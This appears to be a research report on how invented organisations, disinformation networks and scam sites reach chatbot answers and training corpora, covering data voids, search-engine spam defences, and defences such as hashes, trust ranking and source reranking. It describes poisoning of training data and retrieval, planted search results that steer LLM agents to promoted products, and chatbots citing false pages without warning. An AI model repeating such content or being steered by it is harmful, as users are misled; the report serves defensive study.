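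On average, ordinary users can post on about eight of each tool's ten most-cited sites. The people who run these platforms decide which posts to allow, but an AI company's software separately selects what to cite, so a post allowed as one user's opinion can become evidence in an answer. Posting more articles also brings more citations, but with diminishing returns. A topic with one article on the Chinese platform Sohu received 24 citations and another with 20 articles received 128, although the two topics also differed in subject and publication time.

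Formatting seems to matter less than GEO vendors suggest. Guerra and colleagues gave 46 of their pages features that earlier research had linked to citation, such as statistics and a summary near the top, and left these features out of the other ten. They found no significant difference in citation between the two groups. They could rule out a doubling of the odds of citation, but not a smaller effect.

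Claims attached to breaking news succeeded most often, and conspiracy theories least often. Newly coined terms were close to the average. Every claim in the experiment filled some kind of void, so claims about invented names had no clear advantage.

Asking sceptically did little to keep the false page out of chatbots' answers. The page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 34% of answers to excited ones, differences that could be due to chance. But when chatbots cited or repeated the page, they expressed doubt more often in answers to sceptical questions (41%) than in answers to neutral ones (16%). In total, 109 of the 504 answers (22%) cited or used the false page without any warning, which is a better estimate of how often a user would be misled than the headline figure of 31%.

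### Local news sites and online shops

Journalists and companies have also measured how often chatbots cite deceptive sites that other people built. The US broadcaster NPR investigated a network of sites with names like the Kalamazoo Beacon in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026). The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about one candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR could not find out who ran the network.

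NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions, and 19 of the answers cited the network. ChatGPT cited it for all five candidates in a Michigan city council race. Few other outlets cover such contests in detail, so these questions come close to a data void. The questions do not represent everything voters ask, and NPR initially asked each one only once. When NPR later repeated one question five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time but did not always call the candidate's affordability plan the most detailed.

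The sites were all set up on 15 September 2026, about five weeks before the test, so ChatGPT must have found their claims through search.

Gemini cited none of the sites and declined to answer seven of the questions. This may reflect Google's search results more than Gemini's judgement. At least one of the sites had appeared on Google's first results page in early October, but none did when NPR ran its tests. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action".

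The outlets were deceptive, but what they published was not necessarily false. Most of the articles were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. The main harm was that ChatGPT presented campaign material as local reporting.

Shoppers who rely on these answers risk losing money. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands, whether the brands ship abroad and what their regional websites are. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of those answers, 57% recommended the risky shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

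Many of these shops impersonated real retailers or used the names of defunct ones, so the results cover more than fabricated entities. But smaller brands had the worst results, which fits the data-void explanation. A large brand's own pages and years of press coverage can crowd out a fake shop, while a small brand may have only one website.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of Kremlin-linked websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard described this as "grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that they enter training data or the search results that chatbots read.

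A study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The researchers attributed the Pravda citations to data voids, mainly because of which prompts produced them.

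| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |

The Pravda network's sites appeared in chatbot answers only for narrow claims that mainstream outlets had not covered. If flooding the web had made chatbots more likely to use the network's sites in general, they should have appeared in answers on well-known subjects too. An audit made up of narrow claims like these will therefore find more Pravda citations than one that includes well-known falsehoods.

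But the choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate for those prompts would be 21 out of 160, or 13%. Differences in how the audits counted false answers probably explain some of the rest. According to the Harvard study, NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The study also criticises NewsGuard for using prompts designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing its full set of prompts or coding rules.

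An audit's overall rate also depends on which chatbots it includes. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, while Copilot and Grok did so in 3.8% of theirs in Switzerland. Two Gemini replies to the same prompt disagreed about 17% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the others. The 416 answers also cover only 13 prompts, and another 13 could have given a noticeably different rate.

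The Harvard study makes a good case that data voids explain the Pravda citations, but it gives weaker evidence against grooming through training data. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers must have another explanation. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, yet nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. A model that had learned a false claim in training would give this kind of answer, with no link to the claim's source. The researchers consider hallucination unlikely because several chatbots supported the same false claims, but training on the same web pages could also explain that agreement. Comparing answers with web search on and off would help settle the question.

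Later evidence strengthens the case that data voids are enough to put false claims into chatbot answers. The Global Disinformation Index gives the same explanation in its 2026 report on Russian sites. Guerra and colleagues needed only one page per claim, and ChatGPT cited NPR's network of 37 sites when the sites were five weeks old. A false claim can therefore reach an answer without many pages repeating it or any change to the model's weights.

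The Harvard researchers also acknowledge that someone can create a data void deliberately. The inventor of the Tarnwick Institute does this by choosing a name that nobody has used. For invented entities, manipulation and missing information are therefore compatible explanations. The researchers suggest that news organisations could fill data voids before false claims do, but reporters cannot do this for an institute that has not yet been invented.

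## What search engines learned from fighting web spam

A chatbot that searches the web relies on the search engine to keep bad pages out of the results. Search engines have fought web spam, meaning pages or links made to gain a search ranking they do not merit, since the 1990s. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011), a survey of about 250 publications, describes a repeating cycle in which engineers ranked pages by a feature that useful pages shared, publishers of useless pages learned to imitate it, and the engineers looked for a feature that was harder to imitate.

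Spam and falsehood are different things. Under a 2001 test quoted in the survey, a technique isn't spam if people would still use it in a world without search engines. A website for the imaginary Tarnwick Institute could pass that test if its inventor only wanted to impress journalists. Real companies can fail it. In 2006 Google temporarily removed the German sites of BMW and Ricoh from its index for manipulation. Search engines have therefore spent decades learning to detect attempts to gain ranking, which often accompany fabrication but do not prove it.

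### Words on the page

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by how well their words matched the user's query. A standard formula gives word *j* on page *i* the weight

*w(i, j)* = (occurrences of *j* on page *i* / all words on page *i*) × log(*N* / *nⱼ*)

where *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *nⱼ* is the number that contain the word. The first factor rises when a page repeats a word, and the second is larger for rare words. A page's author has complete control over the first factor, so spammers filled pages with popular search terms, a practice known as keyword stuffing.

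Someone who invents a name also has a good deal of control over the second factor. In a collection of a billion pages, using base-10 logarithms, this factor is 1 for a word that appears on 100 million pages and 8 for a name that appears on ten. The ranking for "Tarnwick water" would therefore depend mostly on "Tarnwick", which only the inventor's pages contain.

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise spam from a page's content alone. They inspected every page in a random sample of 17,168 English pages that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004, and labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam. The crawler already discarded some spam, so the share on the web as a whole was probably higher. In separate samples grouped by type of address, about 70% of .biz pages were spam, compared with none of the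 .edu pages, which belong mostly to American universities.

Spam pages differed from others in simple ways. Many repeated the same text, which makes a file easy to compress. A typical page shrank to about half its size, but of the pages that shrank to a quarter or less, 70% were spam. Pages with titles of 24 words or more were also more likely than not to be spam. Ntoulas and colleagues then measured how ordinary each page's wording was. They split the text into overlapping runs of three words and calculated

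score = −(1/*k*) Σ log P(run)

where *k* is the number of runs on the page and P(run) is how often that run occurs in the whole collection, as a share of all runs. Spam was more common at both extremes. Pages that repeated stock phrases had very low scores, and pages of random words had very high ones.

No single measure worked well on its own, so the researchers combined the measures in a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that a program learns from labelled examples. The best version had ten trees, each trained with extra weight on pages that the earlier trees got wrong.

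| Method | Spam pages caught | Pages misjudged, out of 17,168 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression alone, the best single measure | 27.9% | 2,068 |
| One decision tree | 82.1% | 788 |
| Ten trees with a weighted vote | 86.2% | 526 |

The 526 mistakes in the last row were 327 spam pages the program missed and 199 legitimate pages it flagged. Those 199 were only 1.3% of the legitimate pages, but in a collection of a billion pages with the same mix, the program would wrongly flag nearly 12 million.

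These figures describe the spam of 2004. Ntoulas and colleagues expected their results to get worse as spammers adapted, and hoped to add better ways of recognising machine-written text. Text from language models now lacks most of the clues their methods used. A model chooses probable words, so its three-word sequences look ordinary, and a report it writes on water filters has a normal title and doesn't repeat itself.

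### Links as votes

A link seemed harder to fake than a word, because someone else usually has to put it on their own site. PageRank, which Google's founders developed in the late 1990s, gives each page a score based on the links it receives:

*r(p)* = *a* Σ *r(q)* / *L(q)* + (1 − *a*) / *N*

The sum runs over every page *q* that links to page *p*, and *L(q)* is the number of pages that *q* links to, so a page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The decay factor *a*, usually 0.85, is the share of its score that a page passes on, and *N* is the total number of pages. The formula models a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. The more often this reader visits a page, the higher the page's score.

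The last term gives every page a small score just for existing. Link farms exploit this by creating many pages to collect these base scores and directing them all to one page.

A web of seven pages is enough to show the problem. Page A links to B, and B links to C. Three farm pages link only to X. C and X have no outgoing links, and the calculation simply drops the score that they would have passed on. Each page starts with a base score of 0.15 / 7, or about 0.021. The scores for C and X are then:

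- B = 0.021 + 0.85 × 0.021 = 0.040, so C = 0.021 + 0.85 × 0.040 = 0.055
- X = 0.021 + 3 × 0.85 × 0.021 = 0.076

X ranks above C, although no page outside the farm links to X. Two farm pages would have been enough.

The same thing happened on the real web. Castillo and Davison cite a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 owed their position to link manipulation. Ordinary people could also manipulate rankings together without a link farm. During the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers around the world linked to George W. Bush's home page with the text "miserable failure", and several search engines then returned it as the first result for that phrase. The links came from genuine sites with real readers, so counting links more carefully would not have exposed the campaign.

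### Starting from sites that people have checked

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, removed the free base score. They started from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. If people check a small set of pages and find them good, the pages that those link to are probably good too, and so are the next ones along, with less certainty at each step. The formula is

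*t* = *aTt* + (1 − *a*)*d*

and its terms are:

- *t* is the list of trust scores, one for each page.
- *T* is a table of links. The entry in row *p* and column *q* is 1 / *L(q)* if page *q* links to page *p*, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying *T* by *t* passes each page's score along its links.
- *a* is the decay factor, again 0.85.
- *d* is the list of starting scores. It divides a total of 1 equally among the pages that people have approved, called seeds, and gives every other page 0.

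PageRank is the same calculation, except that its *d* gives every page a starting score of 1 / *N*.

With A as the only seed in the seven-page web, A scores 0.15 × 1 = 0.150. B receives 0.85 of that, or 0.128, and C receives 0.85 of B's score, or 0.108. The farm pages score zero, so X does too, and a thousand more farm pages would not change that. But suppose B gains one link to X, perhaps because a visitor left it in a comment. B's score is now divided between two pages, and C and X each get 0.85 × 0.128 / 2 = 0.054.

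| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank after B links to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.021 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.040 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| C | 0.055 | 0.108 | 0.054 |
| X | 0.076 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Each farm page | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |

A single careless link thus raises X to the same level as C, an honest page. In Tarnwick's case, this could happen if one reporter linked to the institute's site without checking that the institute exists. Gyöngyi and colleagues knew of this weakness and mention unmoderated message boards and useful-looking pages that spammers build to attract links.

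In 2005 Google and other search engines introduced a marker called nofollow, which lets a site's owner deny ranking credit to links that visitors post. The marker doesn't affect the text around the link, so a comment about Tarnwick can still enter a training corpus.

### How TrustRank performed

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on about 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They first looked for sites that led to many others through chains of links, since these would spread trust furthest. After removing those that no major web directory listed, they examined the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178 as seeds. A seed had to be free of spam and run by a clearly identifiable authority, such as a government body, university or company.

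That second requirement is unusual because someone has to look for the organisation behind the website. Tarnwick would probably have failed it. But the requirement applied only to seeds, so a site nobody had examined could still receive trust through links.

To test the scores, the researchers divided the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, from highest to lowest, and sampled 50 from each. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were suitable for the test, and 135 of those were spam. When they grouped the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. With PageRank, nearly 20% of the sites in the second group were spam, and the figure reached 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. These percentages are rough, because each comes from at most 50 sites and one researcher judged all of them, but the difference in the top groups is still large.

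TrustRank did much less to sort the remaining sites. If a search engine had kept only the top ten groups, 86% of the sampled sites it kept would have been good, compared with 82% in the whole sample. It would also have lost 45% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites, or 43% of the total, had no links from other sites, so they all scored zero whether they were good or not.

Gyöngyi and colleagues were not troubled by this, because sites without links rank low in search results anyway. That is reasonable for a search such as "water filter", where many better-linked pages can rank higher. But in a search for "Tarnwick Institute", there is nothing to put above the inventor's page, so it can come first even with a trust score of zero. Reordering the results achieves nothing in a data void, so the search engine has to leave the page out or show a warning.

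*Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 follow-up to TrustRank, points out that a small seed set may leave out some subjects and favour larger communities of sites. It calculates trust separately for each topic and then combines the scores. Its best version reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with ordinary TrustRank. Common Crawl's link score uses no list of approved sites, so it measures how well connected a site is but doesn't directly show whether anyone has checked it.

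### Judging the whole site

Some signs of spam appear only when many pages are compared. A program that produces a million pages, for example, tends to leave regularities that people would not. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork proposed looking for statistical outliers among very large numbers of pages, and found that the outliers were highly likely to be spam.

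They worked with two crawls from 2002 and early 2003, of 150 million and 429 million pages. According to *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), a blog summary of the paper, their manual checks found spam in 61 of 751 sampled pages from the first crawl (8.1%, give or take about 2 points) and 37 of 535 from the second (6.9%). These rates are lower than the 13.8% that Ntoulas and colleagues found in 2004, but the crawls differed too much to show a trend.

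*Content evaluation*, a patent application by the same three researchers (Manasse, Fetterly and Najork, 2006), explains their tests in more detail. One test counts how many pages receive a given number of links. The count normally falls smoothly as the number of links rises. In their example, a crawl should contain about 2,000 pages with exactly 1,001 incoming links, but it contains 369,457. Independent authors would not produce such a spike by accident, so a program probably gave every page in a huge link farm the same number of links.

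Other tests look at how a site is built and run:

- Thousands of website names may all lead to one machine, so that one publisher looks like many.
- Every page on a site may have almost exactly the same number of words, which suggests that a program filled in a template.
- The pages may change almost completely from one week to the next.
- A site may have large clusters of pages that are nearly identical.

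Outliers can also be legitimate sites. Manasse and colleagues point out that social networks and communities of personal pages may have huge numbers of host names on one machine. Their tests find unusual sites, so someone still has to decide which are spam.

Evidence about one spam site can also help a search engine find others by the same operator. Castillo and Davison describe a method that strips the words out of each page's code and compares what remains. Two sites with the same remaining code may have the same operator, so a search engine that has caught one can examine the other. Manach uses shared advertising accounts to link sites in a similar way. This evidence is better than prose style because writing new text takes an operator almost no effort, while opening a new payment account takes some. Matching code has become less informative, though, since thousands of unrelated small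 businesses use the same website builders.

In February 2011, Google began to lower the ranking of whole sites for poor content, with a change later known as Panda. It targeted sites full of shallow or copied text, and Google said that it noticeably affected about 12% of searches in the United States. A second change, Penguin, followed in 2012 and targeted manipulative links. The quality of the rest of a site could now lower the ranking of its good pages or raise that of its poor ones, so a respected site's reputation became worth buying or renting.

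### The conduct of the publisher

In March 2024 Google announced three spam policies that deal with what publishers do and why.

Scaled content abuse means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little benefit to users. Google's older rule covered automatically generated text. The new one applies no matter how the pages were made, so Google doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote them or rely on error-prone AI detectors.

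Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address to exploit its previous owner's reputation. The reuse of the Center for Governmental Studies' old address looks like an example.

Site reputation abuse means placing pages on an established site to take advantage of its ranking, as when a newspaper's website hosts a third party's coupon pages. Google gave publishers two months to comply with its policy against this. In November 2024 it added that such pages violate the policy even if the site is involved in producing them.

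Google expected these policies and related ranking changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and later put the reduction at 45%. It has not published the data or the definition behind that number, so outsiders cannot check it. Google also updates its spam detection several times a year, with updates in June and December 2024 and in August 2025. Search Engine Roundtable reported that another update finished rolling out in June 2026.

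None of the three policies forbids inventing an institute. The Hanover Institute's hundred reports in little more than a week might count as scaled content abuse, but only if Google concluded that their main purpose was to manipulate rankings and that they did little for users. The contractor says they had a different purpose. Intent is at least as hard to establish as truth, and Google would have very little evidence of intent if an institute published one careful report a month.

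In 2026, Google expanded the definition of spam on its policy page to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and notes that it applies existing rules without adding new ones. According to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into AI answers.

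The wording closes a gap, because vendors of generative engine optimisation could previously argue that a chatbot's answer was not a ranking. But it covers only Google Search. A site that Google removes can still appear in answers from a chatbot that uses another search engine or its own index. This is probably why ChatGPT still cited the Kalamazoo Beacon and its sister sites in NPR's tests when Google's first results pages no longer included them.

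### Measured limits

Spam still reaches the top of search results after two decades of work to keep it out. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues spent a year tracking the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They looked for affiliate links, which pay a site's owner when a reader buys something, and for signs that a page had been written for search engines.

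Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the search results did. The researchers made this comparison using a plain search system, which had no commercial ranking for publishers to study, on a large open collection of web pages. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler text. Google's updates improved the results only temporarily, as one would expect if publishers adapt.

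These results probably overstate the problem for searches in general, because an affiliate link doesn't make a review false and product reviews are among the most profitable subjects on the web. The study also ended before the policies of March 2024. Its most useful finding for work on fabricated entities is that spam had become hard to distinguish from ordinary content. Many of the pages were neither clearly useful nor clearly deceptive, and an engine that removed them all would remove honest reviews too.

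Experiments on AI search show a similar pattern. In Guerra and colleagues' tests, Gemini used false pages on established websites far more often than those on new ones. Judging sites by their age and history evidently kept many false pages out, but it also helped false pages on older sites, which had earned their reputations with earlier, honest content.

### The price of trust

Ntoulas and colleagues argued that a search engine only has to make effective spam "more expensive than genuine content", not catch all of it. In 2005 that looked achievable, because spammers earned little from each visitor. Castillo and Davison cite an estimate that spammers received about $6 for each sale of Viagra and a few dollars for each sale through Amazon or eBay. Few visitors bought anything, so a spammer needed millions of page views to make a profit.

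Language models have changed this calculation for any defence that works page by page. Suppose a filter catches 86.2% of spam pages, as the best one did in 2006. An operator who wants 1,000 pages to survive must publish about 7,250. At two cents a page, that costs $145 instead of $20, which is about seven times as much but still trivial.

Removing a whole site from Google hurts its operator more, because the operator loses the site's address, its age and all the links it has gathered, which new text cannot replace. The operator loses even more if Google acts against every site they own. A few hundred operators launched most of the sites on Manach's list, and they are far easier to pursue than thousands of separate sites. But they have shown that they can launch new sites quickly, so removing their old ones has a lasting effect only if new sites have to wait a long time before they can earn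 anything.

This approach works less well against influence campaigns, because a government that funds an institute doesn't need to recover its money through advertising. It can afford a good site, wait for the site to age and pay people to promote it. The main thing it can't simply produce for itself is recognition from independent sources that have checked the institute. Even this signal can fail, as it did when reputable outlets reported the Burke Institute's index.

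Ranking sites by trust also penalises honest newcomers. A real water charity founded this year would have a new address, few links and no press coverage, and TrustRank would give it a score of zero, the same as Tarnwick. Established sites can also lose traffic when ranking rules change. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, reported in 2024 that it had lost most of its traffic from Google while large magazines with thinner reviews ranked above it. This is the publisher's own account, and nobody outside Google can say exactly why its ranking fell. But any signal that takes time and money to acquire favours organisations that are old, large or rich. A search engine can reduce this bias by showing unproven sites when people search for them by name, but those are the results where a fabricated institute needs to appear.

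### Why training is less forgiving

A search engine can start with a poor guess about a site and correct it later. If Google discovers that Tarnwick is imaginary, it can remove the site from later search results. A developer who discovers this after training cannot easily remove what the model has learned, so a filter for training data has to be right when the developer builds the corpus.

Search engine operators also learn of their mistakes sooner than model developers do. They can see which results people click and how quickly those people return to the results page, although spammers can fake this behaviour too. A site's owner notices when visitors disappear and can appeal. If a training filter removes an honest charity, the charity will probably never find out. Leaving it out does little harm to the model's overall performance, so a developer may be tempted to filter strictly, but models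 already have the least information about small organisations like this.

The delay before a model's release helps its developer in some ways. A spammer can check a page's search ranking every day and adjust the page, but someone trying to influence a model's training must wait months for the release and then cannot easily tell which pages had an effect. Castillo and Davison explain that search engines keep their most important signals secret so that publishers cannot optimise for them. The largest AI companies do not publish their filters either. Open projects do, which lets outside researchers check the filters but also lets publishers study them.

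The months between a crawl and a model's training also give other people time to investigate a site. News organisations exposed the Hanover Institute within weeks of its first report. A developer who builds a corpus from the August 2026 crawl a year later can use those findings. Most fabricated sites have not been exposed, however, and the developer learns nothing new about those by waiting.

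## Defences for training corpora and for retrieval

A developer can try to keep the Tarnwick Institute's pages out of a training corpus, or change what a chatbot does when a search returns them. Most published defences check where a text came from, when it appeared, or whether other texts agree with it. Researchers have tested very few of these defences on fabricated organisations.

### Source standing and comment sections

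Developers can give text from established sites more weight in the corpus, or leave out sites below some threshold. Search engines do something similar with methods such as TrustRank, but these fail once a trusted site links to the fabricated one.

Graf and colleagues suggest three more specific changes, none of which they have tested. Developers could remove readers' comments when they extract a page's text, or filter comments separately from the article. This would stop a false comment from getting through the filter just because the article above it does. But removing all comments would also lose useful ones, such as a reader's correction.

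Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as a warning sign. This requires at least two copies, and many domains are missing from some crawls. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no realistic limit on how much a web page may change between visits, so a large change is weak evidence of tampering.

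These proposals deal with text that outsiders add to other people's pages, so they would miss Tarnwick's own site. Giving less weight to pages with open comment forms would even leave Tarnwick's site with slightly more weight than the site of a local newspaper that has one.

Website software may be a better place to stop false comments. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' data, and its default settings let people comment without an account. Changing that default could protect many sites, but would make it harder for ordinary readers to comment.

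### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can change the content behind a web address listed in a dataset, or time a false Wikipedia edit to coincide with a snapshot, and they propose defences against both attacks. Against the first, they recommend that the dataset's maintainer publish a hash of the file at each address. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. The downloading program discards any file that does not match its published hash. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers.

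Most changes to files are innocent, so a strict hash check discards many harmless files. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62% of the images still available, including any that their owners had only resized. It would also accept a Tarnwick page that was false from the start, because a matching hash only shows that the file has not changed since the maintainer recorded the hash.

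The timing attack works because Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order. From past edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, a false edit would get through only if the copying happened before an editor reversed it. Editors took 2.5 hours on average, so the protected share would be about

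1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 90%.

Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The released text would be slightly older, and the method depends on someone noticing the error. A one-day delay would not have kept out Ron Stoner's card-game title, which editors removed only after he publicised it. Common Crawl has no editors to correct its pages.

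### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". Software can extract similar links from a passage and look them up in the graph. Alber and colleagues built a check of this kind for medicine. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, they had found that a model was more likely to write medically harmful text when misinformation made up 0.001% of its training tokens. An automatic check is attractive because having experts read a whole corpus would be impractical and far too expensive.

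Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that the check Alber and colleagues used to screen a model's answers caught 91.9% of harmful content, while about a fifth of its alarms were false. A developer could run the same check on a training corpus, but harmful passages would be much rarer there, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

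The method suits medicine because researchers have already recorded most established drugs, diseases and treatments. For example, the graph contains both metformin and measles but doesn't list one as a cure for the other. The software can therefore flag a page that claims metformin cures measles, even if the page comes from a respected source.

The invented organisation Tarnwick is missing from the knowledge graph, but so is a real water charity that opened last year. A developer who treats all unrecorded names alike will therefore either remove both or keep both. Adding more organisations to the graph would prevent some real ones from being removed, but a missing entry still would not show that an organisation is invented. The developer could, however, use the graph to catch a false claim from Tarnwick about something the graph does contain, such as the effect of chlorine on bacteria.

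### Evidence that an organisation exists

Official registers can show that a company or charity legally exists. The Hanover Institute would apparently fail this test. But someone can register a company under an invented institute's name, and registration does not prove that the company does any research. Registers also leave out many real organisations, including informal groups and institutes within universities, and they contain few of the experts a website might name.

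Archive dates can expose an invented history. If Tarnwick's site lists annual reports going back to 2009 but the oldest archived copy is from last month, a checker has good reason to investigate. A similar comparison exposed the backdated Zenodo papers. The age of a web address is much less useful, because many machine-written sites use old addresses.

The absence of other mentions is also weak evidence that an entity is fabricated. Jung and Gonen relied on it to choose their invented names, but they acknowledge that real things may be missing from the corpus they searched and that its text ends in 2023. The name itself is little help either, since two people rated a sample of the invented names as plausible as the names of rare real things, although invented entities had less specific names.

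### Counting independent sources

An entity described by ten unconnected organisations probably exists. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar rule for training data, accepting a claim only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop someone who controls a single site, but anyone with a network of sites could still fake independent agreement.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how well this imitation works. They gave 13 models real search results, with up to three of the top ten entries replaced by false ones promoting a particular product or service. The 44 questions covered health, finance, law and consumer technology. On average, the models recommended the promoted product in 14.2% of cases when one page was presented as an authoritative source. The figure rose to 24.8% when three apparently unrelated pages promoted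 the same product, and to 37.2% when three pages formed a chain of citations.

Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in 39% of cases with one false source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made little difference. Removing duplicates alone would therefore not stop the more effective version of the attack, which uses several different sources. These percentages apply only when the false pages have already reached the search results.

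Text similarity is a poor way to tell whether sources are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) tested it on reports that drew on the same evidence in different words, and on reports that drew on separate evidence in similar words. At every similarity threshold, the method misjudged at least 84.6% of one group or the other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that a similarity detector never recognised news articles rewritten by a language model. Sites that one person has written from scratch are even harder to identify as related, because they do not copy one another.

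Telling a model where its sources came from can help if the information is correct. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro became more doubtful when a note traced several reports to one origin, and that notes falsely calling the reports independent had no effect. But an incorrect note about a shared origin also made it reject true news. Such information had no effect on another model, phi4.

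Information about a text's source also has to come from someone other than its publisher. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a message that claimed a privileged source, even when nothing confirmed the claim. Anyone who controls the text can add such a claim. Ownership records, shared advertising accounts and hosting data are better evidence, although a well-funded campaign can keep these separate for each of its sites.

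### Saying that a name is unknown

A model that has never encountered an institute should answer that it does not recognise the name. *HalluLens* (2025) tests this with invented businesses, events and products, and counts any information a model provides about them as an error. Training a model to decline more often reduces these errors, but can also reduce the number of correct answers. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about common, real things.

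Web search can help chatbots avoid describing an invented entity as long as its name appears nowhere online. Jung and Gonen noticed that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often declined to describe invented names when they could search, probably because the search found nothing. They did not measure this effect, and they warn that it may also lead models to reject real things that are poorly covered outside English. The protection disappears once someone puts up a website, because a search for Tarnwick then returns a professional-looking page instead of an empty result.

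A chatbot therefore needs an alternative to describing the Tarnwick institute as real or declining to answer. *Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that developers should define what AI agents do when evidence is absent or conflicting. Here, a chatbot could answer, "I found only the institute's own website and could not confirm its claims elsewhere," which would be accurate whether or not the institute existed.

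### Weighing the pages that a search returns

Retrieval software can reduce the influence of doubtful sources before the model reads them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a reliability score for its type of source:

new score = relevance × reliability

Suppose a Tarnwick page has a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.3, while a health agency's page has 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying the two scores gives the Tarnwick page 0.27 and the agency's page 0.45, so the agency's page ranks higher. In tests on 120 health documents, a very small collection, this method retrieved fewer false documents and improved precision. However, a search for Tarnwick's name may find no agency page to rank first.

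Some systems instead look for the answer that most retrieved passages support. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines passages in subsets and selects a result close to the majority. It kept attack success low and lost little accuracy on clean data, including in a comparison with eight retrieved passages, 20% of them false. This works if most passages are sound, but someone who invents a name may have written every page that contains it.

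Models can still answer incorrectly when most of the available evidence is true. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles about invented subjects, so that models could not answer from memory. When they put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model averaged 6.61 searches and page views per question, barely more than the 6.45 it averaged without the false article. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

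Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too heavily on the top result, but they did not test other positions. Chen and colleagues tested them and found that position made no significant difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Requiring an agent to find corroboration before it answers, which Shah and Ozgur suggest but did not test, may therefore be more useful than reordering the results.

Chen and colleagues tested a simpler measure, a standing instruction to examine sources and compare their claims. The instruction reduced the share of answers that recommended the promoted product, but not to zero.

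| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |

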